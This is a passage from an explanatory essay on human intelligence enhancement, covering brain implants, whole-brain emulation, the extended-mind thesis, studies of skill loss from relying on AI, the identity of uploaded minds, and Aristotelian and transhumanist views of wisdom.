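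A healthy person may gain less from a faster connection than these figures suggest. Someone who types 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2025 that people work at roughly this rate in many tasks, although their senses take in about a billion bits a second. If thought is that slow, a faster connection won't speed it up. The implant would have to do some of the thinking, and we would then need to ask how much of the resulting intelligence was the person's.

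Whole-brain emulation would replace the biological brain with a computer. It would require scanning a brain in enough detail for the computer to reproduce how its parts affect each other. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and some 50 million connections. It was the largest whole brain mapped by then. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 600,000 times as many. Scientists had mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm by 1986, so the largest number of neurons mapped doubled about every four years. At that pace, a map of a human brain would take until early next century, though a trend drawn from two points could easily be wrong by decades.

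A map is also not enough for emulation, because it leaves out much of what determines how strongly neurons affect each other and how they change with experience. Almost forty years after mapping the roundworm's nervous system, researchers still had no emulation that reproduced everything the worm does. Results for the fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues used a simple simulation based on its wiring to correctly predict which neurons help it feed and groom itself. If emulation ever works for people, an emulated person could think faster than a biological one and be copied many times, within the physical limits on any computer.

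### Is a notebook part of the mind?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that minds already extend beyond the skull. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook serves as his memory. He always carries it, can consult it easily, and trusts what is written in it without checking.

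Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can affect thinking without being part of it. A pencil helps someone do long division, but it doesn't do the division. Clark and Chalmers can answer that a single neuron doesn't do the division either. As with an AI model and its harness, how good Otto's memory is depends on which system we mean. He has a poor memory for addresses unless we include his notebook, which makes it a good one.

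On the extended view, human intelligence has been growing outside the head since the invention of writing, and its final form might include everything that people reliably think with. A chatbot fits this view less well than a notebook does. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote the entries himself, whereas a chatbot gives its users new claims, some of them false. Users would be wrong to trust it as automatically as Inga trusts her memory, and if they check every answer, using it is more like consulting another person.

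### Does relying on AI weaken unaided thinking?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people use AI and then lose access to it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in the exam, when nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not measurably lower exam scores.

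Adults show a similar pattern. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations generally learned more than those who let it write the code.

Experienced people may lose skills too. At four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. The rate fell to 22.4% afterwards in colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so another change, such as in the doctors' workload, may explain the drop. A much-publicised MIT study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. But it had only 54 participants, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show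 that the brain has lost anything.

AI can also strengthen unaided thinking. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class. Professional Go players, who had made little progress for decades, began to choose better moves after AlphaGo, partly by trying moves nobody had played before. In these cases people still had to do the thinking, unlike a student who copies an answer. But the experiments lasted weeks at most, and no one yet knows what happens to people who grow up with an assistant that will do nearly all their thinking if they let it.

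### Would the copy be you?

Suppose a scanner reads your brain without harming it and a computer runs an emulation from the scan. The emulation remembers your childhood and insists that it is you. But you are still in the scanner, and you would probably object to being killed just because the copy worked. If the scan had destroyed your brain, the emulation would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn a copy into you.

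Chalmers describes a more gradual procedure, in which surgeons replace 1% of the brain each month with circuits that do the same job. This never creates a second person, and it seems arbitrary to pick one month as the time of death. He concludes that gradual uploading would most likely preserve the person. But many small steps can add up to a large change even if no single step seems decisive, as when someone goes bald one hair at a time.

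People who think we are essentially living animals, as the philosopher Eric Olson does, will say that an upload is never you. Those who think a person consists of connected memories, intentions and character can accept that an upload is you, but they have trouble with two copies, which can't both be identical to you unless they are identical to each other. Derek Parfit thought this showed that identity matters less than we suppose. He thought we should care instead about whether someone in the future will be psychologically connected to us in the right way, which can be true of two people at once.

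Whether an upload or a merged mind would be human depends on what "human" means. Biologically, an emulation isn't a member of any species. But if being human means having a human upbringing, language and attachments, an emulation could begin with all of them and slowly lose them as it changed itself. Pearce expects more continuity. He thinks our successors will also be our descendants, because people will edit their genes with the help of AI and get brain implants.

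### Wisdom and care

Aristotle thought that young people could be excellent at geometry but not practically wise. A wise person sees what a particular situation calls for, which takes experience as well as reasoning. Someone who gained 50 IQ points at fifteen would still have only fifteen years of experience. Aristotle also held that a person can flourish only over a complete life, because one good day isn't enough to make anyone happy.

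There is some evidence that people can be wiser than others yet score lower on reasoning tests. In 2010 Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked Americans to discuss stories about social conflicts. Older people were more likely to consider several points of view and to admit how little they knew, even though they did worse on tests of fluid reasoning. A later study found little difference between age groups in Japan, so age alone may not be the cause.

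Alison Gopnik adds that no human intelligence develops alone. Young chimpanzees can feed themselves by about the age of seven, while children in foraging societies depend on others until at least their mid-teens. Their long childhood gives them years to explore while parents, grandparents and others protect them. Most definitions of intelligence describe the pursuit of goals, whereas good care helps someone else become able to choose and pursue goals of their own. If Gopnik is right, making every adult faster and more focused wouldn't perfect human intelligence, and might harm it if those adults became less patient with children.

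Transhumanists, who want people to be free to go beyond present human limits, can accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If wisdom takes experience, 80 years may be too few, and ageing weakens memory when people have the most to remember. Bostrom argues that longer health, greater understanding and richer emotions would let people realise values they already hold. His and Sandberg's point about evolution supports this view, since evolution selected for leaving descendants, which need not make people as wise as possible.

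Bostrom and Ord also proposed a "reversal test" in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad to make people more intelligent, we should ask whether it would be good to make them less intelligent. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is best. A follower of Aristotle could answer that our abilities and lifespan fit together, so changing one might spoil the rest. That is a fair reason to be cautious about large changes, but not to refuse a pill that only prevented dementia.

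The two views conflict more directly when parents choose a child's abilities. The bioethicist James Tabery told Michigan Public that parents who had paid for a smart child might blame the child for doing badly at school. Transhumanists can reply that parents who pay for private schools sometimes do the same, and that most parents love a child who disappoints them. But with an average gain of six points, many parents could still be disappointed, and a child who knows what they paid for may find it harder to want something else.
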